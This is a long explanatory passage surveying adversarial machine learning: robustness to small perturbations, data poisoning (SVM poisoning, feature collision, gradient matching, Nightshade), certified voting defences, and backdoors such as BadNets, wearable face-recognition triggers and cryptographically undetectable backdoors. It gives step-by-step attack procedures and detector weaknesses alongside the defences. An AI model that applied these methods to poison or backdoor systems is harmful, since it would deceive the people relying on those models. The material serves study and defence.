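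People recognised one set of new signs as well as the standard ones and the other set slightly less well. But the program designed each set to resist one type of attack, and Shua and colleagues knew of no defence that handles both. They tested the signs in synthetic pictures and put up no real ones. A country would have to replace its signs and retrain the cars that read them, so the idea is more practical for new standards than for existing roads.

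### Does small-norm robustness matter for security?

Real attackers need not stay within a max-norm budget. The phishers in the NIST taxonomy cropped and blurred their pictures, and the people who cheated ID.me wore masks and wigs. Training a network against changes of 8/255 gives it no particular protection from these methods. Robustness to one kind of perturbation may not extend to others. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark of 16 defended models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths in which accuracy under the worst attack was lower than random guessing. Bartoldson and colleagues also consider the norm itself a flawed measure, since it allows changes that fool people.

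Defenders of the research reply that small perturbations are a minimum test. A model that fails when no pixel moves by more than 8 levels will also fail against an attacker who may do more. RobustBench also lists other uses for robust models, including security applications, easier interpretation, adaptation to new tasks, and resistance to perturbations not seen in training. AdvXL supports the last of these, because Wang and colleagues trained it only against max-norm attacks and it still kept 70.4% accuracy under an L2 attack, about 14 points more than the best earlier model trained in the same way. The claim that robust models classify images more as people do is less certain, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) disputes it.

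Robustness to small perturbations would help directly where a person might notice tampering, as with a photograph that someone asks a chatbot to check. For a camera at a border or on a car, where an attacker can use a mask or a sticker, a high score on RobustBench is weak evidence of security. A low score is still a warning, because even a very restricted attacker could succeed.

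## Poisoning that lowers accuracy or changes one chosen prediction

Suppose a classifier sorts numbers into two classes. Its training data are 0, 1 and 2 for class A and 6, 7 and 8 for class B. It places its boundary at 4, midway between the class means of 1 and 7, so it assigns an input of 5 to class B. An attacker then adds one training point, 17, with the label A. The mean of class A rises to (0 + 1 + 2 + 17)/4 = 5, the boundary moves to 6, and the classifier now assigns the unaltered input of 5 to class A.

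A poison labelled A at position p moves the boundary to (31 + p)/8. A targeted attack could use p = 10, which puts the boundary at 5.1 and changes the prediction for 5 but leaves all six original points on the correct side. Availability poisoning aims to cause as many errors as possible, so p = 24 would suit it better, because the boundary moves to 6.9 and the classifier also gets the point at 6 wrong.

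### Choosing data while the victim trains on it

Unlike an evasion attacker, a poisoner cannot treat the weights as fixed, because every change to the data produces a different trained model. Researchers write this as a bilevel problem, with one optimisation inside another:

max over P of L(V, w*), where w* minimises the training loss on D and P together.

D is the clean training data, P is the poison, and V is a set of other examples on which the attacker measures the damage. The victim solves the inner problem by training. In a targeted attack, V can be a single picture with the label the attacker wants, and the attacker minimises L instead.

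To solve the outer problem with gradients, the attacker has to know how the trained weights respond when a poison moves. In the number example, moving the poison by 1 moves the boundary by 1/8. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, derived the equivalent formula for a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that leaves the widest possible margin between two classes. Only the examples on the edge of the margin or on the wrong side of that edge determine where an SVM's boundary lies. As long as a small movement of the poison doesn't change which examples these are, the boundary shifts smoothly. The attack has five steps:

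1. Copy an example from the class under attack and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the SVM with this example included.
3. Compute how the loss on V would change if the example moved, taking the retraining into account.
4. Move the example a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 7s and 1s, with 100 training pictures. In the runs they show, a single poison raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The results varied widely between runs, and one picture has far more influence among 100 than among the 60,000 in the full MNIST training set. The attacker also had to control the label, because a person sorting the pictures would have labeled the starting example a 7, not a 1.

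### Why deep networks need a shortcut

The general formula for the weights' response uses a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights. For p weights, storing the matrix takes memory proportional to p², and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on a small digit classifier with over 450,000 weights. The matrix for that network would have about 200 billion entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached an exact minimum of the loss, but engineers usually stop training a network before that.

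Muñoz-González and colleagues instead trained for a limited number of steps and then traced those steps backwards, recomputing the earlier weights rather than storing them. With 100 training emails, poisoning 15% of the data raised the error rate of two linear spam filters to as much as 30% and that of a small neural network to 25%. Ten poisoned examples among 1,000 training digits hardly affected the digit classifier but raised the error rate of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%.

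For linear classifiers, the exact calculation may not be worth the extra computing time. *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) reports that a faster heuristic did at least as much damage as the exact methods.

### Changing one prediction with correctly labelled pictures

Researchers made more progress attacking deep networks when they aimed to change a single prediction. They also turned to clean-label poisoning, which does not require the attacker to control the labels.

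Influence functions estimate how the loss on one test picture would change if a training picture changed slightly and the victim retrained. This is the same derivative that Biggio and colleagues used, but *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) approximates it without building the large matrix. Koh and Liang tested it on transfer learning, in which a developer reuses a network that someone has already trained. They retrained only the last layer of Inception v3 to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 pictures, and the model classified 591 of 600 test pictures correctly. By altering one training picture, chosen separately for each test picture, they reversed 57% of the correct answers. Altering two reversed 77%, and altering ten reversed all but one. The changes were so small that saving the pictures as ordinary 8-bit image files, which round pixels to whole brightness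 levels, would have erased them.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used a simpler method, feature collision. Let f(x) be the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, t the target picture and b an ordinary picture from the class the attacker wants. The poison is the picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖₂² + β‖x − b‖₂².

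The first term makes the network represent the poison almost exactly as it represents the target, perhaps a fish. The second keeps the poison looking like b, perhaps a dog, so it gets the label "dog". To fit the poison, the retrained last layer has to move its boundary so that the region around both representations counts as "dog", and the network then classifies the fish as a dog too.

On the same task, Shafahi and colleagues tried 1,099 targets, and one poisoned example was enough to succeed against each. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The task was unusually easy to poison because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit almost any odd example.

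A single poison failed when the victim retrained every layer, because the earlier layers learned to tell the poison from the target and the collision disappeared. Shafahi and colleagues then made 50 poisons from different pictures and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. The poisons made up 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. When the victim retrained every layer starting from trained weights, about 60% of these attacks made the network label a bird as a dog.

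### Matching gradients

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, poisoned networks trained from scratch. If attackers could put the target into the training set with the wrong label, ordinary training would teach the network that label. They can get a similar effect by altering other pictures so that their gradients with respect to the weights point the same way. Let g be the gradient for the target with the wrong label, and h the sum of the gradients for the poisons with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

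1 − cos(g, h).

For example, if g is (3, 4) and h is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A small gradient step on the poisons then lowers the loss for the wrong label 96% as much as a step of the same length chosen to lower that loss directly. The attacker computes the gradients on one trained network and relies on them also being aligned at the weights the victim's network passes through during training.

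Developers usually flip and shift training pictures at random, which can make the poison less effective. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the pictures poisoned and a max-norm budget of 16 brightness levels, these random changes reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. The rate recovered to 91% when Geiping and colleagues also applied random flips and shifts while computing the poisons, much as expectation over transformation does with camera angles.

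On ImageNet, the researchers altered 0.05% of the training pictures by at most 8 levels per pixel. A new network trained on the altered data gave the target the attacker's label 80% of the time. Computing such poisons took less than four hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for MetaPoison, an earlier method that simulates several training steps. The researchers also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains models without revealing how. With 0.1% of the pictures altered by at most 32 levels per pixel, one of five runs gave the target the attacker's label.

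### How much the training setup matters

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that many published success rates depended on unusual experimental choices. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in a reconstruction of its original test, but only 51% when the victim used the more common optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, and randomly flipped and cropped the pictures. Some "clean" poisons were also plainly visible, including a picture of a cat altered beyond recognition.

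They therefore built a benchmark with random targets, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 1% of the data poisoned. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10. The convex polytope and Bullseye attacks are variants of feature collision that surround the target's features with those of several poisons.

| Attack | Transfer learning, known network | Transfer learning, unknown network | Training from scratch |
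|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

The ranking is not stable either. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, Bullseye succeeded 44% of the time against networks trained from scratch, compared with 32% for gradient matching. The percentage of training data poisoned is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because success rates changed with the size of the dataset even when the percentage stayed the same.

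When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target picture from left to right, feature collision worked only 7% of the time. This is discouraging for an attacker with a physical target, because someone who wants a security system to overlook a particular suitcase can't know exactly which picture the camera will take. Targeted poisoning is a more realistic threat when the attacker can submit the exact file later.

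### Adversarial examples as training data

Perturbations designed for evasion can also ruin a model's accuracy if they are in its training data. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a network on adversarial pictures with their original labels and found that it could not classify ordinary pictures. They reported that this did much more damage than earlier methods designed for poisoning.

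This is the reverse of Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, in which perturbed pictures of dogs labelled "cat" taught a network to recognise normal cats. If the label stays "dog", a new network can learn that the cat patterns in the perturbation mean "dog", and it then misclassifies real cats. Fowl and colleagues confirmed both effects, since their pictures became useful for training again when relabelled with the adversarial labels.

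An attack like this normally alters the whole training set, which few outsiders can do. It suits the owner of a picture collection who wants to publish it without letting others train on it.

### Data that models cannot learn from

Researchers call pictures altered for this purpose unlearnable examples. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) uses error-minimising noise, a perturbation that lowers the training loss instead of raising it. Training changes the weights less when the model is already nearly right. In the softmax classifier, a picture whose correct label gets 99% probability has a fiftieth of the effect of one whose correct label gets 50%. If the noise alone is enough to predict the label, the network learns little besides the noise, so it does poorly on later pictures that lack it.

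A developer can undo this with adversarial training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that further perturbing the protected pictures raises their loss, so the network learns from their content again. The paper proposes noise that keeps the loss low even under adversarial training. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) identified pretraining as another weakness of the protection, which matters because developers often start from a pretrained network.

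Most owners control only a fraction of the pictures a developer collects, and researchers disagree about what protection should then achieve. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) argues that if 70% of the pictures are protected, the model should perform as if it had trained only on the other 30%. Some methods lower accuracy further. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a network trained on a clean half of the data reached 91.16% accuracy, and adding protected pictures lowered this to 69.68%. In *When Priors Backfire*, adding protected pictures to clean ones usually raised accuracy slightly. A developer who notices a drop in accuracy can leave the protected pictures out. That would satisfy an owner who only wants to be excluded, but the developer could still train the model on the remaining pictures.

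### Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade

Several free tools offer this kind of protection to the public. Fawkes alters photographs of a person's face before they go online, so that a face-recognition model trained on them should fail to recognise the person in an unaltered one. Glaze and Nightshade are for artists whose work may end up in the training data of image generators. According to the University of Cambridge (2025), Glaze hinders a model from extracting an artist's style, while Nightshade makes the model associate that style with unrelated concepts. *Nightshade* (2023) presents the attack as prompt-specific, meaning that it corrupts the images a generator produces for chosen words.

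There is independent evidence that Nightshade works against developers who take no precautions. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) fine-tuned an image generator on 10,000 pictures, some of them poisoned. With the standard encoder, which compresses pictures before the generator learns from them, the attack succeeded even when only a small share of the pictures was poisoned. A generator with an encoder trained to withstand perturbations resisted the attack.

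It is much more doubtful whether the protection lasts. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, pointed out that users alter a photograph once, but the alteration has to fool every model that anyone later trains on it. A developer can keep the photographs and wait for a better method. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) adds that the protection must survive filtering and work on unknown architectures while staying faint enough for artists to accept.

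Tests since then support the objection:

- Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, got past all the popular style-protection tools they tested with simple steps such as enlarging the pictures with standard software. They judged the imitations in a user study.
- Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a program on public examples of poisoned pictures to recognise the perturbation and subtract it. According to the University of Cambridge, it detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and removed the protection effectively.
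- *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) needed no specialised program, only ordinary models that redraw a picture.

The tools can still be useful against a careless developer. *Nightshade* aims to encourage developers to license their training data, which is a more modest goal than permanent protection. How much pressure developers feel to do so depends on the cost of cleaning scraped pictures, and these tests suggest that the cost is falling. An artist who posts work today can't count on the perturbation to protect it for years.

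### Removing harmful points and limiting their pull

A developer can try to filter poison out of the training data, which researchers call data sanitisation. One way is to compare each example's label with those of its nearest neighbours. In the opening example, the point at 17 is labelled A, but its nearest neighbours, 8, 7 and 6, all belong to class B. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) applies this test to a network's features and discards examples whose labels differ from their neighbours'. The test suits feature collision, which puts a picture labelled "frog" among the aeroplanes. Gradient matching doesn't create this mismatch, and Geiping and colleagues found that their poisons were distributed like clean pictures, so filters did little better than guessing.

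Robust losses keep every point but limit its influence. A mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so distant points influence it more, whereas a median minimises the sum of absolute distances and gives every point equal influence. If the opening example used medians, the centre of class A would be at 1.5 after the attack, and the boundary would move only from 4 to 4.25. The input of 5 would stay in class B wherever the attacker put the single poison. Robust losses help against extreme values, but a clean-label poison need not have an unusually large loss.

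Differentially private training limits each example's influence by adding noise to the gradients. In Geiping and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### Voting among separately trained models

Voting can guarantee that a limited amount of poison will not change a prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into k parts and train a separate model on each. A fixed rule assigns every example to a part using only the example's own content, so adding or removing a picture affects one model. The models then vote. If the leading class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the attacker can add or remove at least

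⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

training examples without changing the answer. Here t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if not, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 50 models cast 30 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 8 for other classes, and ties go to "cat". The bound is (30 − 12)/2 = 9. Each added or removed picture can at worst turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote. Nine changed votes would make the count 21 to 21, which "cat" still wins, but a tenth could make it 20 to 22. Altering an existing picture counts as removing one and adding another, so the guarantee covers only four altered pictures.

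Levine and Feizi also reached a median of nine additions or removals on CIFAR-10, using 50 models. Each model trained on only about 1,000 pictures, and the vote was right on just 70.16% of the test set. On MNIST, where a model can learn from far fewer examples, 1,200 models withstood a median of 448 additions or removals with 95.85% accuracy. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn features from all the pictures, and 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 withstood a median of 392 changed labels with 89.02% accuracy.

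The general guarantee on CIFAR-10 covers far fewer changes than the 500 pictures altered by the attacks in the benchmark. Those attacks might still fail against the vote, but the proof no longer guarantees it. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the bound by using each example in several models in a planned way. Better voting schemes may not add much more. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn from as few examples as possible.

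The guarantee holds regardless of how the attacker designed the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it therefore extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool the models if they were trained on clean data.

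## Backdoors planted through training images

Feature collision and gradient matching change a network's answer for one picture, which the attacker has to choose before the victim trains the network. A backdoor attacker teaches the network a trigger, a pattern that changes the answer for almost any picture containing it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) did this with a few bright pixels and ordinary training. Detectors find many simple triggers, but cryptographers have since proved that under certain conditions no practical test can find a backdoor planted by a dishonest trainer.

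### BadNets step by step

Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays another company to train a network, or downloads a finished one, and checks its accuracy on private test pictures before accepting it. The dishonest trainer works as follows:

1. Choose a trigger, such as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit.
2. Copy some of the training pictures and add the trigger to the copies.
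3. Label the copies with the answer the attacker wants.
4. Train the network on the originals and the copies together.
5. Once the customer is using the network, show it a picture with the trigger.

An attacker who can only contribute data can carry out the first three steps and leave the training to the victim. Gu and colleagues sometimes also had to adjust the training settings, which only the person training the model can do.

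BadNets tested all 90 pairings of a true MNIST digit with a different target digit. With the trigger present, the network gave the target digit at least 99.9% of the time. Its error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data. In a more complicated version, the trigger made the network classify each digit as the next one up. This network misclassified 0.48% of ordinary digits, compared with 0.50% for the clean network, and the trigger failed 0.56% of the time. The attack still worked when images with the trigger made up 10% of the training set.

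### Why accuracy stays high

The bottom right corner pixel of an MNIST picture is always black, with a value of 0. A training step changes each weight in proportion to its pixel's value, so ordinary digits never change a weight attached to the corner pixel, and only the triggered copies do.

The logistic regression model from the FGSM example had four inputs and gave a score of 0.7 for class 1. Suppose it has a fifth input, the trigger, which is 0 in all normal examples and 1 in the attacker's copies, and the attacker labels the copies as class 0. Training on them makes the fifth weight negative. If that weight reaches −5, the same input with the trigger scores −4.3, and the probability of class 1 falls from 67% to 1.3%. Without the trigger, the fifth weight has no effect and the score is still 0.7. Training on the copies also changes the other four weights, but the normal examples counteract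 this.

Deep networks can separate the two tasks in a similar way. Gu and colleagues found filters in the digit network's first layer that responded to the trigger. In a traffic-sign network, they found groups of neurons near the output that activated only when the trigger was present.

Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because test pictures don't contain the trigger. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the same high accuracy. To find the backdoor by testing, the customer would have to guess the trigger.

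### Stop signs with a Post-it note

For the traffic-sign experiment, Gu and colleagues trained the object detector Faster R-CNN on 8,612 pictures of American stop, speed limit and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note stuck on the sign. The attackers wanted the detector to classify stop signs with the trigger as speed limit signs.

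| Trigger | Average accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy on speed limit signs without the trigger | Stop signs with the trigger labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest network | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A customer who checked each kind of sign separately might have become suspicious of the network with the bomb trigger, even though the averages look harmless. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, though they report only one such picture.

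A backdoor can also survive partial retraining. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of the backdoored American network and retrained the remaining layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9% accurate without the trigger and 61.6% accurate with it, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network derived from a clean one. If the attackers multiplied the weights leading into the neurons that respond to the trigger by 20 before releasing the American network, the Swedish network's accuracy fell to 45.1% with the trigger and 68.3% without it.

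### Fainter and less regular triggers

A yellow square is easy to spot in a training set. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) instead blended a whole image faintly into each poisoned picture. With an opacity α of 0.02, a pixel of brightness 100 under a trigger pixel of 200 becomes 102. The attacker can use a low α in training, where someone may inspect the pictures, and a higher one when attacking the trained network. Chen and colleagues added 115 such pictures to a face-recognition dataset of about 600,000, using a Hello Kitty cartoon as the trigger. When they blended the cartoon into other faces with α = 0.2, the network gave the attacker's label with at least 85% confidence in 83% of cases. The 115 pictures were about 0.02% of the data, but they were all labelled with the same name, one of 1,283 in the dataset, and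 the average name had fewer than 500 pictures.

In a clean-label backdoor, as in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. This makes the trigger harder to teach, because a network can recognise a picture of a cat labelled "cat" without it. Attackers therefore often add an adversarial perturbation that makes the cat harder to recognise. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) compared clean-label attacks with attacks that change the labels, using CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. The networks classified about 87% of ordinary pictures correctly. On pictures containing the trigger, accuracy fell to 72% for the simple clean-label attack, 42% for the version with perturbations, and 11% to 13% when the attacker had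 changed the labels.

Other attackers vary the trigger from image to image, so that no fixed pattern recurs in the training set. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: IAD, whose triggers depend on the input, and WaNet, which slightly warps the image's geometry. The survey by Li and colleagues also includes backdoors in vision-language models, triggered by a mismatch between an image and its text, such as the wrong colour for an object.

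### Sunglasses, tattoos and earrings

To use a backdoor in front of a camera, an attacker needs a trigger they can wear. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven ordinary objects. They trained three face-recognition networks on sets in which 25% of the pictures showed a trigger and were labelled with one chosen person's name. The table gives the share of new photographs with the trigger that each network identified as that person. Without a trigger, the networks identified about 10% of photographs as that person, as expected with ten people.

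| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Earrings also made the networks less accurate on ordinary photographs, with DenseNet's accuracy falling to 63%. These networks rely on the middle of the face, and earrings hang at its edge. Their size was not the problem, since the tattoos were about as small. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the attack's success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%.

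Few outsiders could poison a quarter of a training set. In a more realistic test, the attackers supplied pictures of only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset and put triggers in a quarter of those pictures. Sunglasses still worked every time, dots 85% of the time and white tape 68%. The attackers could also add triggers digitally instead of photographing people wearing them, because networks trained on digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded to real ones.

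### Triggers and adversarial patches

An adversarial patch, like the one that made a network output the label "toaster", exploits a normally trained network, so the attacker has to compute its pattern. A backdoor attacker can choose almost any pattern as the trigger, including sunglasses from a shop, but the backdoor works only if the victim trains on the corrupted data or uses the corrupted weights.

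Gu and colleagues tested a yellow square as a backdoor trigger on traffic signs. The square lowered the accuracy of a network trained on clean data from 90.0% to 82.0%, perhaps because it covered part of the sign. A network they had trained to give random wrong answers when the square appeared was 1.3% accurate on images containing it. Training a new network on clean data would remove this backdoor, whereas an adversarial patch might transfer to the new network.

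### What the defences assume

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are methods for detecting poisoned images in training data. Both analyze a trained network's internal activations on the images in each class and rely on poisoned images producing different activations from clean ones.

The spectral method finds the direction in which this activity varies most and discards the pictures that lie furthest along it. Suppose clean pictures have a variance of 1 in every direction, and a share q of the class is poison, centred a distance d from the clean pictures. The variance along the line between the two groups is then

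1 + q(1 − q)d².

The spectral signatures defense looks for a direction in which the features of a class vary unusually widely. Suppose 5% of the images in a class are poisoned, and their mean is d standard deviations from the mean of the clean images. If d is 8, the variance along the line between the two means is 4.0, compared with 1 for clean images alone, so the direction stands out. If an attacker can reduce d to 2, the variance is only 1.19. Activation clustering instead divides the images into groups and checks whether one group activates different neurons.

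Neural Cleanse examines the trained network and needs no poisoned data. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign every picture to that class. A backdoor should make the pattern for its target class unusually small. Suppose the pattern sizes for ten classes are 20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 97.5, and the median distance from it is 12.5. The method multiplies this distance by 1.48 to get 18.5, then divides each class's distance from the median by 18.5. The class with size 20 scores 77.5/18.5 = 4.2, above the usual limit of 2. This works if the trigger is small and the same in every picture. Neural Cleanse can miss triggers that cover the whole picture, such as a blended image or a warp.

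STRIP, a defence for networks already in use, blends each incoming picture with random clean ones. If the network's prediction hardly changes, the picture probably contains a trigger strong enough to survive the blending.

Pruning removes neurons whose activity looks suspicious, such as those that stay inactive on clean pictures. It relies on the backdoor having its own neurons, as in Gu and colleagues' networks. Fine-tuning trains the network a little more on clean data to try to remove its response to the trigger. This would fail in the five-input example, because the fifth input is always 0 in clean data, so its weight would stay at −5. Deep networks share weights between tasks, so fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, but Choudhary and colleagues found the effect inconsistent.

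### When the assumptions fail

Wenger and colleagues tried four of these defences on all their physical triggers except the earrings. Neural Cleanse detected 60% of the networks with the dot trigger, 30% with tape, 10% with sunglasses and none with tattoos or bandanas. Spectral signatures found only 41% to 45% of the poisoned pictures, and removing those and retraining lowered the attack's success rate by less than 2%. Activation clustering flagged 58% to 74% of the clean pictures by mistake. STRIP caught 11% to 41% of the pictures with triggers.

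Their explanation is that real objects activate many of the same neurons as ordinary faces. The high poisoning rate may also have contributed. The dataset covered ten people, and 25% of all pictures were falsely labeled with the target's name, so the poison would have outnumbered the target's real photographs by about three to one. A method designed for cases where poison is the minority could then discard the real photographs instead.

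An attacker who knows the defence can deliberately break its assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues cite an attack that defeats detection methods based on a network's internal activity by keeping poisoned and clean pictures close together in that activity. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) describes Adap-Blend, which is hard to detect in the internal activity but visible in the pictures, and WaNet, which is hard to see in the pictures but easier to detect in the activity. It also mentions Grond, which is hard to detect in the pictures, the activity and the network's weights.

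Of the 183 papers on backdoor defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average success rate of attacks against the spectral signatures defence rose from 41% with 0.5% of the data poisoned to 95% with 20% poisoned. On ImageNet, only Metasift, which filters the data before training, stopped the attacks while keeping the networks useful, with an accuracy of about 71%. On CIFAR-100, however, it reduced accuracy to about 13% even when none of the data was poisoned. The experiments used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might have given better results.

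In tests, Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, Unicorn and BAN, detected BadNets backdoors in several kinds of network but missed successful ones planted with Narcissus, a clean-label attack. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) assembled a much larger test collection of 382 clean and 4,320 backdoored networks, along with 240 networks backdoored by attacks adapted to its own detector. The datasets have at most 200 classes, so the collection can't establish how detectors perform at ImageNet's scale.

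Narrowing the search can make a backdoor's trigger easier to find. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) looked only for wearable objects, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The method included the right object in its top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

### A trigger or just a feature?

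Khaddaj and colleagues argue that detecting backdoors requires assumptions, however well the detector is engineered. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. A network trained on these pictures tended to label other things "cat" when they had a hat. Cats in hats are unusual but plausible, and a similar pattern could occur in honest data. ImageNet already contains a pattern like this that nobody planted, and adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network label it "tennis ball". A detector given only the pictures and labels has no general way to tell a planted pattern from a natural one.

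Every defence therefore has to assume something about the trigger or the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues chose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a network's average output on pictures with a feature, after training on k other examples of that feature. The feature's strength is

g(k + 1) − g(k),

the difference that one more example makes. A successful trigger must be strong at some point, because the network ignores it when k is zero and obeys it after training on all the poison. To estimate these strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then removed the 10% of examples that seemed to support the strongest feature.

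The table shows accuracy on test pictures that contain the trigger after each defence. A high figure means the backdoor no longer works. ISPL is a defence based on the assumption that poisoned examples do not help a network classify clean ones.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels, 1.5% poison | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
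| Clean-label with perturbations, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label without perturbations, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The method did well in all eight tests, though it lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. But in one test with 5% poison, half of the data already contained so many triggered pictures that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. The researchers had to use smaller subsets to make the trigger visible again.

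Their argument is limited to detection from the dataset alone. A developer who knows that every picture of a cat in a hat came from the same supplier has evidence beyond the pictures themselves. The tennis ball example also shows that a developer may want to remove a harmful shortcut regardless of who caused it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors would escape any detector, including future ones, that runs in a realistic amount of time. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could later sell applicants a tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

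One of their constructions works for any model. The trainer adds a check for a valid digital signature hidden in the input, and the classifier changes its answer if it finds one. Forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible, so the bank could not find an input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. An expert reading the code might notice the check, so the backdoor is hidden only from someone limited to sending inputs.

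Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read all the weights requires stronger conditions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it possible for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but secretly replaces the random numbers it uses. Distinguishing the replacements from properly drawn numbers would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. The proofs do not cover an attacker who can only poison data, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that spectral methods would probably expose such an attack.

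Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers networks trained in any way, but requires even an honest trainer to scramble the finished network with a cryptographic technique that is still impractical. Choudhary and colleagues hide a backdoor in ordinary pretrained image classifiers by changing a few weights in the last layers and masking the change with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Neural Cleanse and two other detectors did little better than guessing. The researchers' proof that the backdoor is undetectable compares the backdoored network with a clean one that has similar noise in its weights, so it does not apply if the customer can obtain the original weights.

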